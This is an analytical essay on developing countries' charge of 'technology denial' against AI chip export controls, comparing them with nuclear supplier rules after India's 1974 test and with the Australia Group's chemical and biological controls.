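# Developing countries' resistance to AI controls as technology denial

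## What technology denial means and which states complain of it

Technology denial is the charge that export controls presented as security measures keep developing countries from technology they need and are entitled to. Governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America have made this charge for about half a century, first against controls on nuclear equipment, then against controls on chemicals and biological agents, and most recently against controls on AI chips and models.

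The charge would matter most in a case like this. Attackers use an AI model to plan and carry out an attack that kills several thousand people. Within weeks, the chip-producing coalition (the United States and the partners that design advanced AI chips, make them or build the machines that make them) proposes binding controls. These would require a licence to buy or rent large amounts of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. They would also make data centres report their biggest customers and ban anyone from publishing the trained parameters of the most capable models. One country affected by the controls makes no advanced chips and had nothing to do with the attack. Its banks and hospitals rely on foreign models, and its one large data centre is half built. Its government can accept the controls, refuse them, or ask for access to the technology and a share of the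 benefits in return for accepting.

The attack, the proposal and the government are hypothetical, but the controls are less so because the United States already licenses AI chips country by country.

### Three complaints under one name

"Technology denial" combines three complaints: that the rules discriminate, that the wrong body wrote them, and that they hold back development. Brazilian reactions to a recent American rule show how these complaints can arise separately. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued a rule that requires licences for advanced AI chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

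Discrimination means that the rule treats similar states differently. BIS gave the same ground for all five countries, a higher-than-normal risk that chips would leak to places such as China, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026). The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) objected that the rule groups Brazil with four Southeast Asian hubs without explaining why, and guessed that the reason was a project under construction at the port of Pecém. The rule also treats buyers within Brazil differently, since a buyer whose ultimate parent company is in the United States needs no licence as long as monthly reports go to BIS, while a Brazilian-owned data centre does need one. A single published set of criteria, with a way off the list for states that meet them, would remedy this complaint.

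In her column *Entre Washington e Pequim*, Antonelli (2026), the director of a Brazilian institute, calls the American security case serious and accepts that no country has to hand strategic technology to its adversaries. But she objects that Brazil's decisions about its own infrastructure now depend on a foreign power. Only a seat and a vote in the body that sets the rules would answer that objection, even if the criteria improved.

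The complaint about development concerns a rule's results, regardless of who wrote it or how evenly it applies. *An Open Door*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a fear that countries unable to adapt or build AI models will fall into a new cycle of "digital colonialism". It projects that, if present trends continue, Latin America will receive 3 per cent of AI's economic benefits, and Africa, Oceania and the less developed Asian markets outside China will together receive 8 per cent. It also warns that American controls aimed at China could spill over onto developing countries trying to build their own systems. The remedy for this complaint is material support in the form of chips, cheap access to models, money and training.

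However, most of the obstacles that CSIS lists would remain without export controls. The cost of a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability) has grown by a factor of two to three a year for nine years, and only a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet. Governments that blame export controls for their lack of an AI industry often overstate the controls' effect. The technology denial argument would be stronger against a binding cap on compute, since a cap would shut out even states with the money to build a frontier model.

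A state can hold any one of these complaints without the others:

- The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967. India sat on the committee in Geneva that negotiated the treaty, and refused to sign because it considered the result discriminatory. Exclusion from the drafting was not the trouble.

- Suppose that the coalition drafts a licensing rule by itself and applies it to its own companies on exactly the same terms. An outsider could not call the rule discriminatory, but could still say that nobody had asked it.

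- Suppose instead that every state in the world agrees to freeze the construction of large data centres. The freeze is equal on paper and everyone wrote it. It also leaves the compute where it already is, and the cost falls on countries that have not built yet.

Because these complaints differ, an offer made in negotiations can answer one and leave another unresolved. A country given free computing time, for example, would still be on a list of suspects, and a seat on a committee would not get it any chips.

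### The Non-Aligned Movement and the Group of 77

Two groups voice these complaints in diplomacy. The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), founded in 1961, has about 120 members, most of them developing states. It often takes common positions at the United Nations and in disarmament treaties. The Group of 77 began at a UN trade conference in 1964 and now has more than 130 members. It negotiates on trade, finance and development, often jointly with China. Most developing countries belong to both groups.

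Neither group has a single shared interest. Both work by consensus, so a joint statement records wording that no member would block, which is weak evidence of how any member would respond to an actual offer. The NAM includes India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons; Iran, which is under sanctions; and Singapore, whose economy depends on trade with the chip-producing coalition.

All five countries in the November rule belong to the Group of 77, and all but Brazil, an observer, belong to the NAM, but they responded separately. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the next day that his government could facilitate American checks on companies there but maintained that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Malaysia's trade minister said that data-centre operators should comply.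 Brazil's government was considering a challenge but was not greatly worried, and believed that Washington has broad control over the supply of these chips in any case, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*.

These were reactions to a licensing rule in ordinary times, and an attack could change governments' calculations. Still, the five developing countries here responded differently, which is a reason to doubt that "the developing world" would give a single reply.

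### Who makes the chips and who hosts them

How much a refusal would hurt a state depends first on whether the state can get chips from anyone else. At present it mostly cannot. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the American company Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with their own chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. China's Huawei is the obvious alternative, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts its output in 2026 at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power, and says the share could be around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. A government's threat to buy from China is therefore more credible for AI models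 than for hardware.

Many states that make no advanced chips hold other positions in the AI supply chain. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain into 137 elements and distinguish the positions a country's companies hold from those on its territory. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four, including semiconductor assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link by itself gives a government control.

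The first attempt to map where AI chips are hosted, rather than made, came from Oxford. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, is a census of public cloud compute, which any paying customer can rent. It lists every "cloud region" (a cluster of linked data centres in one area) that six large American and Chinese providers offered in October 2023, and records which of five Nvidia chip types customers could rent in each. It also draws on interviews with ten experts. The census found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries had AI chips, and 49 of those 101 were in China and the United States.

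Lehdonvirta and colleagues then sorted the world by the quality of the chips:

| Class | What it hosted in October 2023 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | Nvidia A100 or H100 chips, suited to training models | 17: the United States, China and 15 others |
| Compute South | Only the older V100, better suited to running finished models | 13, among them Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa |
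| Compute Desert | No public cloud AI compute | All the rest |

The classes do not closely match diplomatic groups or chip-making capacity. India and Singapore, both NAM members, fell into the Compute North, while Taiwan, which fabricates nearly all the chips in question, fell into the Compute South. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a state in the Compute North can inspect a model before anyone trains it there, while one in the Compute South can only decide which finished systems run on its territory. Rich countries in the Desert can build their own capacity or rely on allies, but poor ones have few prospects of influencing AI through compute.

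The census is a rough measure. It tallied regions, not chips, so a site with a handful of processors counted the same as a very large one. It also left out Google's own chips and all private clusters. The experts thought better data would probably make the concentration look worse.

The earlier count is also out of date. A later Oxford count, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found 132 regions with AI accelerators in 33 countries, 24 of them with infrastructure for training. Some of the increase may come from a broader definition of the relevant chips. Malaysia shows how quickly an entry can go out of date. In October 2023 it had one region with V100s. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calculates from Epoch's data that sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, added computing power equal to about 700,000 H100 chips between January and October 2026.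 The likely tenants were Chinese companies, so this computing power was probably Malaysian or Indonesian only in location.

More countries now host AI compute, but it is not more evenly distributed. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips that China makes itself. The rest of the world, including Europe and Japan, has received about 18 per cent. An investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, gives yearly figures from the same research: an American share of 60 to 63 per cent from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025, and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, the concentration is growing. An older Epoch AI estimate, for May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15 per cent,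 but it measured the performance of GPU clusters, so comparing it with the newer estimate does not show that China's share has fallen.

Ownership is even more concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Refusing the controls would therefore not bring the hypothetical government any compute, and its banks and hospitals would still depend on companies that have to obey the coalition's laws.

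### Four legal forms of control, and the consent each needs

The coalition could give its controls any of four legal forms.

- A supplier regime is an informal group of exporting states that agree on common export controls, which each then writes into its own law. The members have to consent, usually all of them. Their customers do not, and had no part in writing the rules. An outsider can buy on the group's terms or look for a seller elsewhere, and for advanced AI chips there is hardly anyone else to look for.

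- A Chapter VII resolution is a decision of the UN Security Council that can bind every member state without its consent, as Resolution 1540 did in 2004 on weapons of mass destruction. It takes nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Developing countries have a little more power here than it first appears. Africa, the Asia-Pacific group and Latin America fill seven elected seats between them, and if all seven withheld their votes only eight would be left. That would take more unity than the five countries in the November rule managed. China's veto is the likelier obstacle.

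- A negotiated treaty binds only the states that ratify it. This is the one form in which the hypothetical government can simply say no, and so the one in which it can most easily name a price. Treaties are also slow, which counts against them in the weeks after an attack.

- One state's export order needs nobody's consent abroad. The November rule took effect three days after BIS issued it, and it reaches well beyond the five listed countries. A data centre anywhere outside the United States now needs a licence for American chips if it gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of compute, which ChinaTalk puts at roughly 760 H100s. Countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions, tighter limits on other chips and a lower grade in the American export-control system, according to Diario de Pernambuco.

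A host government's consent can matter in practice even when the law does not require it, because the people who inspect data centres and check shipping papers usually work for that government. American officials seem to know this. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reported that when BIS reviews a licence for one of the five countries, it considers how well that country's export controls work and how far its authorities coordinate with BIS on enforcement. Trade statistics suggest what can happen when enforcement is weak. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. It is not clear from the figures whether Malaysian officials ignored the smuggling or did not notice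 it. But a government that resents a control it never agreed to has little reason to look for such gaps, and it can leave them open without formally opposing the control.

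## Nuclear suppliers' rules after India's 1974 test

Most of the developing countries that complain of nuclear technology denial belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which is at the centre of the dispute. Under the treaty, which entered into force in 1970, five states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and promise to negotiate disarmament. All the other parties give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the inspections and record checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that nuclear material stays in civilian use. In return, they expect help with civilian nuclear technology.

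Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", as long as they keep their promises about weapons. Every party also agrees to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

### Two readings of Article IV

Suppliers and importers disagree mainly about enrichment and reprocessing, which Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention. Enrichment raises the share of uranium atoms that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need only a few per cent and a bomb typically uses about 90 per cent, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or into a weapon.

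Many developing countries read the Non-Proliferation Treaty's phrase "the fullest possible exchange" as a right of access to civilian nuclear technology. They permanently gave up nuclear weapons in return, so in their view a supplier that withholds that technology has broken its side of the bargain.

Goodman (2026), who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, defends the suppliers' reading in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*. He argues that Article IV recognises a right that states already had and does not entitle any state to a particular technology. During the negotiations, several countries proposed amendments to guarantee fuel-cycle technology and fuel supplies, but the final text left these guarantees out. The United States also made clear that the promise to facilitate exchange would not override its export laws.

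The negotiating record supports the suppliers on this narrow point. But a state that has renounced nuclear weapons and opened all its nuclear sites to inspectors has met the treaty's stated conditions for trade. A supplier that still refuses to sell it an enrichment plant is adding a condition the buyer never agreed to.

In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed reliable supplies of reactor fuel for countries that would renounce enrichment and reprocessing. But according to Goodman, some governments suspected the offer was an attempt to take away their right to the technology.

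### How the suppliers' rules grew

Most of the further conditions come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 member governments. It was formed in response to India's test of a nuclear device in May 1974. India had refused to sign the treaty, and it called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use and that used heavy water from the United States.

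The suppliers' own history, published as the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), places their first meetings in London in 1975. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany took part. They met in secret, and no developing country was present. France helped write the new rules although it, like India, had not joined the NPT.

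Besides India's test, suppliers were worried by what FAS's *Fighting Proliferation* describes as exporters' willingness to sell Pakistan, Brazil and South Korea equipment for producing material that could go into weapons. A supplier that turned down such a sale risked losing the contract to a competitor, and common rules reduced that risk.

The rules became stricter in several steps:

- In 1978 the group published guidelines with a "trigger list" of specialised nuclear equipment and materials. Selling anything on the list triggers a requirement for safeguards. The buyer's government also has to give formal assurances about use and security, and needs the supplier's consent before it resells the most sensitive items. At this stage safeguards had to cover what the supplier sold, so a buyer could keep its other sites closed.

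- After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors exposed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which was a party to the treaty. Iraq had bought dual-use equipment that was not on the trigger list and used it to build items that were. Meeting in Warsaw in 1992, the suppliers adopted a second list for dual-use goods. They also agreed to tell one another when they refused a dual-use sale, and to consult before selling what another member had refused.

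- At the same meeting they made "full-scope safeguards" a condition of new trigger-list exports. A buyer without recognised nuclear weapons now had to accept safeguards on all its current and future nuclear activities. India would not do that while it kept a military programme.

- In 2004 the suppliers added a "catch-all" rule, which covers unlisted items when a buyer may intend them for a weapons programme.

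Countries outside the NSG had no vote on its rules, but treaty parties had some influence over the rule that hurt India most. A committee of the treaty's 1990 review conference recommended full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply, and the 1995 conference endorsed the policy after the suppliers adopted it. Non-aligned states took part in both conferences, so the history of the NSG is not simply one of rich suppliers acting against the wishes of poor importers.

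### What non-aligned states object to

The best-known objections come from the members of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a group that does not include India. BASIC's *Keeping the Non in the Non Nuclear Weapons States* (2018) counted 116 NAM members inside the treaty and only India and Pakistan outside it. These countries accepted the treaty's bargain, and at its conferences they say as a bloc that the other side has not kept it.

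Developing countries' demands have changed little. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Working Paper Presented by the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties* (2010) objected to continuing "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries. It argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prohibit the transfer of equipment for being "sensitive" and only requires safeguards on it, so suppliers should drop every restriction on parties that have accepted comprehensive safeguards.

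The Non-Aligned Movement repeated the complaint in May 2026, blaming "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes" in its *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026). The phrase covers two of the three complaints behind technology denial, that states outside the regimes did not write the rules and that the rules single some states out. The third, that the rules hold back development, recurs throughout the rest of the statement. The movement also asserted a sovereign right to the full national fuel cycle.

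The same states want tighter controls on countries outside the treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Safeguards* (2025) makes treaty membership and comprehensive safeguards conditions for any nuclear cooperation with them. So the bloc accepts export controls but objects when suppliers use them on states that have already accepted inspection.

It also fears that voluntary measures will become obligations. Both working papers insist on keeping the two separate, and the record since 1978 gives some reason for this concern. In 2005, for example, the suppliers made effective export controls in the buyer's country a criterion for nuclear sales.

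The suppliers reply that controls make trade possible, because governments sell more readily when they trust buyers not to divert the goods. They add that most NSG members import nuclear items themselves and must give the same assurances as everyone else. In the IAEA circular, they acknowledge outsiders' concern about rules "made without their participation" but deny any aim of depriving states of nuclear technology. Tropepi (2026), speaking for the group's chair in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, even presented the guidelines as helping states exercise their inalienable right to use nuclear energy peacefully.

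The two sides still disagreed at the 2026 review conference. The United Nations' *Main Committee III* (2026), an automatic transcript, records an exchange over the draft final document. Canada objected to language about eliminating "undue constraints" and denied that export controls were undue. Norway did not want the text to suggest that controls were a barrier. Cameroon proposed that any measure denying or limiting the right should have to be justified under the treaty and periodically reviewed by the parties.

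Cameroon's proposal was the more practical objection. It would have left the controls in place and given importers a way to challenge them. Suppliers would have lost some discretion, but they could still have refused to sell centrifuges.

### What suppliers refused and what India built

The suppliers have some evidence that their controls rarely hurt treaty parties. According to the IAEA circular, they have refused listed items to few treaty parties, and almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. This is the suppliers' own account, and it gives no figures. A count of refusals would also miss buyers who never applied because they expected to be refused.

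According to Goodman, the IAEA's yearly spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, about 50 per cent more than inflation, population growth and new members can explain. Over roughly the same period, the number of countries with nuclear power grew from six to more than 30. These figures are evidence against any broad claim that controls have shut developing countries out of nuclear science. They are much weaker evidence about access to enrichment and reprocessing, since IAEA assistance pays for work such as cancer treatment and pest control, which export controls were not mainly meant to stop.

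India is a harder case for the suppliers. Canada broke off nuclear cooperation after the test, and Indian engineers had to finish a Canadian-designed power reactor in Rajasthan themselves. The United States stopped fuelling two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, after a 1978 law required full-scope safeguards. France took over the fuel supply in the early 1980s. The United States later restricted supercomputer sales to India too.

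India responded by building its own industry, adapting the Canadian reactor design and making its own fuel and heavy water. In the 1980s its atomic energy department aimed for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the country reached only about 2,700. The controls were partly to blame, as were shortages of money and delays at home. The loss of foreign fuel hurt the program because India has little high-grade uranium.

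The controls did not keep India from acquiring nuclear weapons, which it tested and declared in 1998. India might have built a larger arsenal with free access to foreign uranium and equipment, but nobody can measure that effect. From the public record, the delay to electricity generation is easier to demonstrate than any delay to weapons.

Other countries might not have been able to do the same. India already had trained nuclear scientists and a plant for separating plutonium a decade before the suppliers first met. Its experience shows how denial affects a state that already has the basic technology. A state starting from nothing would have found it much harder to replace what it was denied.

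### The 2008 exemption

By 2005 the United States wanted a closer partnership with India, but the full-scope rule stood in the way. That July the two governments announced a plan for civilian nuclear cooperation. The NSG works by consensus, so every member had to agree to an exception, which they did in September 2008.

In return, India separated its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones and accepted safeguards on the civilian sites, including 14 of the 22 power reactors then running or under construction. It promised to sign an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers. It agreed to strengthen its export controls, follow the NSG guidelines, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty to end the production of material for weapons. India also said it would support efforts to limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, which the non-aligned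 treaty parties regard as part of their inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) lets members sell India trigger-list and dual-use items for peaceful use in safeguarded civilian sites. Members report approved transfers to one another and can call a meeting if they think circumstances require it. The exemption did not recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty or give it a seat in the group.

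India's position after 2008 compares favourably with that of a developing country inside the treaty:

| | Non-nuclear party to the treaty | India after the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Renounced by treaty | Kept |
| Safeguards | On all nuclear activities | On the sites India declares civilian |
| Nuclear tests | Forbidden by treaty | Suspended by a voluntary moratorium |
| Buying from NSG members | Allowed under the guidelines | Allowed under the guidelines, for civilian sites under safeguards |

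A government that had given up nuclear weapons in order to trade could reasonably ask what it had gained. *Conflicts emerge in NPT discussions over draft agreements*, from the Hiroshima Peace Media Center, reports that Egypt raised this point in treaty talks while non-aligned states were trying to remove praise of the Nuclear Suppliers Group from a draft text. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016) lists the American deal with India among the troubles that preceded the 2010 review conference.

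The NAM's 2010 paper called on all parties to prohibit nuclear transfers to states outside the treaty and to give such states no special status. The demand applied to India as well as Israel, but the paper named Israel several times and never named India, probably because India is a member of the movement.

The procedure was as objectionable as the result. In 1995 the treaty's parties had endorsed full-scope safeguards as a common condition of supply. In 2008 the suppliers waived that condition for India, and most of those parties had no vote. The News International's *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a Pakistani commentary, says that Washington "arm-twisted" other members into agreeing. Pakistan got no such exemption, so its press had reason to be harsh, but the United States did lobby hard.

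There was a serious case for the exemption, which put more Indian reactors under inspection and committed India to the suppliers' export rules. Without it, India would probably have kept its weapons and made no such commitments. However, this argument works best for states that are already too strong to coerce, which is why weaker states found it unfair.

India soon began buying uranium abroad, but its law on accident liability discouraged foreign companies from building reactors there. By 2025 no American or French company had built one under the new terms. EurAsian Times' *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle* reports that a nuclear energy law passed that year has made it much easier for American companies to enter the market.

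### From critic to member, except in one group

Access did not satisfy India for long, because it also wanted a vote. In 2010 President Barack Obama backed Indian membership of four supplier regimes "in a phased manner", according to Military Wiki's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. India then joined three of them:

- the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016
- the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, in 2017
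- the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items, in 2018.

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2016 and is still not a member. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, lists strategic legitimacy and access to advanced nuclear technology among India's reasons for applying. World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016) reported that the suppliers, meeting in Seoul in June 2016, agreed only to keep discussing how states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty might take part. Pakistan has also applied, without success.

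When considering new members, the group takes into account whether they belong to the treaty or an equivalent agreement. This is not formally a requirement, and France was a founder without belonging to the treaty. The larger problem is that any member can block a decision. EurAsian Times identifies China's opposition as the main obstacle, although according to the Pakistani commentary, Switzerland and Austria also resisted in 2016. China had no vote in the three regimes that admitted India because it belongs to none of them.

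In June 2026, India was still seeking support to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* reported polite encouragement from Slovakia during a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, but no sign of a decision.

India's case suggests that even a long-standing objector will accept supplier rules when the offer is good enough. India agreed to follow the NSG guidelines in return for access to nuclear supplies, although it had no say in writing them, and it gained seats in other regimes only years later. A chip-producing coalition might therefore win over an important objector by supplying chips before it offers any share in decisions. Promising the objector a seat would be unwise if a rival could veto its admission.

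However, few governments could expect the terms India received. India had a large market, a nuclear arsenal and strategic value to Washington as a counterweight to China. The hypothetical government with one half-built data centre has nothing comparable to offer. If the coalition made a special arrangement for a country like India, smaller states would have stronger grounds to complain of discrimination, but they would have lost a powerful ally.

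Joining the NSG does not always end a country's objections either. South Africa, a NAM member, chaired the NSG in 2025, a year before the movement again condemned "non inclusive" regimes on behalf of all its members in the treaty. China, also an NSG member, supported developing countries' calls to end discriminatory controls at the 2026 conference. Both can criticise the rules in New York while applying them at home, with little consequence.

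Membership in the older supplier regimes does not settle disputes about a new technology. In June 2026, an American order cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's Claude AI models. Indian commentators compared the order with the aftermath of the 1974 test, although India had by then belonged to three supplier regimes for eight years.

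## The Australia Group and the objections of the Non-Aligned Movement

The main export controls on chemical weapons ingredients began in response to an attack, which makes them in one respect a closer precedent for AI controls than the nuclear rules. In 1984 United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used sulphur mustard and nerve agents in its war with Iran. Their use broke the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using poison gas. Iraq had bought some of the ingredients through legal trade.

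Chemists call these ingredients precursors. One of them, thiodiglycol, is used in inks and dyes but can also be turned into sulphur mustard in one chemical step, so a seller cannot tell from the order what the buyer intends. Several governments responded to the UN finding by restricting exports of certain chemicals, but their rules differed and buyers often got around them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). In June 1985 Australia arranged a meeting in Brussels, where 15 countries and the European Commission agreed to look for ways to make the controls more effective. They became the Australia Group and extended their work to biological weapons in the early 1990s.

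The Australia Group did not include Iran, whose soldiers had been the victims of the attacks that prompted the group's controls. Iran later became one of the group's most persistent critics, because those controls also limited what Iranian companies could buy.

### How the group works

The Australia Group is a supplier regime, like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and its controls work in four steps:

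- Members agree by consensus on common lists of goods that need an export licence. The lists cover chemical precursors, equipment for making chemicals, equipment for handling biological agents, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. They also cover technology and software related to the equipment.

- Each government writes the lists into its own law and decides on each application itself. In the statement from its June 2026 plenary, the Australia Group (2026) stressed that members "determine proliferation risks for themselves".

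- As in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, members tell one another about refusals and consult before approving essentially the same sale.

- Since 2002 members have also applied a catch-all rule to unlisted goods, as nuclear suppliers have since 2004.

Australia Group refusal notices are confidential, so outsiders cannot count how often members turn down buyers in developing countries or check whether the reasons were good.

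At the time of the 2026 plenary the group had 42 member countries, plus the European Union. Most of them are European and none is African. The Australia Group's (2017) membership list had 41 countries, and India, which joined in 2018, accounts for the increase. China, Russia, Iran and Brazil remain outside the group.

### What the two treaties promise

Two treaties ban the weapons that the Australia Group is meant to keep from spreading. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared sites in its 193 member states. Every member of the Australia Group belongs to both treaties, but about 150 members of the chemical treaty are not in the group.

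Each treaty contains a promise about trade similar to Article IV of the nuclear treaty. Under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, members undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology. They must also avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development when they carry out the treaty.

Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention repeats both promises and adds two more. Members may not maintain restrictions among themselves that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken" and that would impede peaceful trade in chemicals. They must also review their existing trade rules and bring them into line with the convention.

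The chemical treaty has trade controls of its own, and non-aligned governments do not object to those:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules | States negotiating in Geneva, developing countries among them | The suppliers |
| Whose purchases they limit | Mainly those of states outside the treaty | Those of any state, though members often relax the rules for one another |
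| What they cover | Chemicals on three schedules | Chemicals, equipment, pathogens, technology and software |
| Who judges the buyer | The OPCW, through declarations and inspections | Each supplier's government |

### May treaty members restrict trade with one another?

The legal dispute is over whether a supplier should keep extra controls on a buyer that belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention and that no treaty body has accused of anything. Non-aligned governments argue that it should not, because the buyer has declared its chemical plants and let inspectors in, as the treaty requires. In their view, a supplier that then refuses a sale because of its own suspicions is judging the buyer's compliance, which only the OPCW should do.

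Suppliers reply that Article XI rules out only restrictions "incompatible" with the treaty's other obligations, which include never helping anyone, in any way, to acquire chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar clause. If a government has intelligence that a factory abroad is diverting its purchases to a weapons programme, allowing a sale to that factory would break the government's own promise, even if the factory is in a member state and inspectors have found nothing. Licensing lets the government learn of the sale in time to stop it. The Australia Group's 2017 statement presents the controls as a way for members to meet their treaty obligations.

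No court has ruled on the question. The treaty texts favour the suppliers when they refuse a particular sale because they have grounds for suspicion. The texts give weaker support to a standing licence requirement that applies to some treaty members but not others, since neither treaty mentions a class of members who deserve easier trade.

Syria is strong evidence for the suppliers' caution. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and in March 2024 the Non-Aligned Movement and China (2024), in *Statement on Behalf of the Members of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)*, welcomed reports that Syria had destroyed all the weapons it had declared. The Assad government fell that December. In May 2026, according to the Australia Group, the OPCW's director-general reported a significant discovery of undeclared munitions, chemicals and related equipment in Syria. However, the treaty's other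 members had suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, so suppliers already had reason to distrust it and can learn little from its case about countries that nobody suspects.

The non-aligned argument is even weaker for biology. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so other countries mostly have to take a member's word that it is complying. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while belonging to it.

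### The promise of 1992

Developing countries came close to getting the chemical controls lifted, at least on paper. In August 1992, when negotiators in Geneva were finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention, several of them objected to a treaty that would leave the Australia Group's controls in place. Australia's ambassador then told the conference, on the group's behalf, that its members would review those controls as the treaty came into operation, with the aim of removing them for states that fully complied with it. This undertaking helped win the objectors' consent.

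After the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, the Australia Group's members concluded that their export licensing was consistent with it and kept their control lists. Iran and others have accused them of breaking a promise ever since.

The suppliers can answer that they only promised a review and stated an aim, and that they never accepted that every treaty member was complying. They can say this because the promise set no date and let them decide whether its condition had been met, which made it weak from the buyers' side. If a chip-producing coalition offers to relax compute controls once inspections are working, governments that remember 1992 will probably want both a deadline and a neutral judge.

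### The biological protocol and its collapse in 2001

Inspections could have removed one of the suppliers' best reasons for extra controls on biology. In 1994 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group to negotiate a protocol, an additional treaty with legally binding measures to check compliance. The group's mandate also covered measures to carry out Article X. The group met in Geneva from 1995 under a Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth.

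Under the draft protocol, governments would declare their biodefence programmes, their high-security laboratories and certain vaccine plants. A new international body would send staff to visit some of these sites and would investigate suspected violations. In return, the strongest demand from non-aligned states such as Iran and Pakistan, often with China's support, was that protocol members drop all export controls on one another except those in the treaty itself. A milder version would have let a country raise a refused purchase with the new body. The United States and other Australia Group members would not accept any text that put their controls in question.

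In March 2001 Tóth produced a compromise that left governments free to regulate exports and created a committee to promote cooperation in peaceful biology. In May, China, Iran, Pakistan and several others insisted that the older draft, with its competing proposals still in brackets, remained the proper basis for the talks.

The American government then ended the negotiations. On 25 July 2001 its envoy, Donald Mahley, rejected the compromise text and added that no redrafting would make it acceptable to Washington. The United States gave several reasons:

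- The inspections would probably not catch a cheat, because the equipment that makes vaccines or brews beer can also grow pathogens, and a small weapons programme is easy to hide or clean up.

- Visits could expose secret biodefence work and the trade secrets of American drug companies.

- The protocol could weaken export controls, since some governments would use it to attack the Australia Group.

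Export controls therefore contributed to the collapse, though they were probably not the main cause. The United States would still have objected to the inspections if every non-aligned government had dropped its demands, and most other delegations, including many from developing countries, were ready to finish the talks on the basis of Tóth's text. Russia also slowed the work with separate demands about defining agents and setting threshold quantities. But the talks required consensus, so even if the United States had accepted the protocol, Iran or another objector might have blocked it over export controls.

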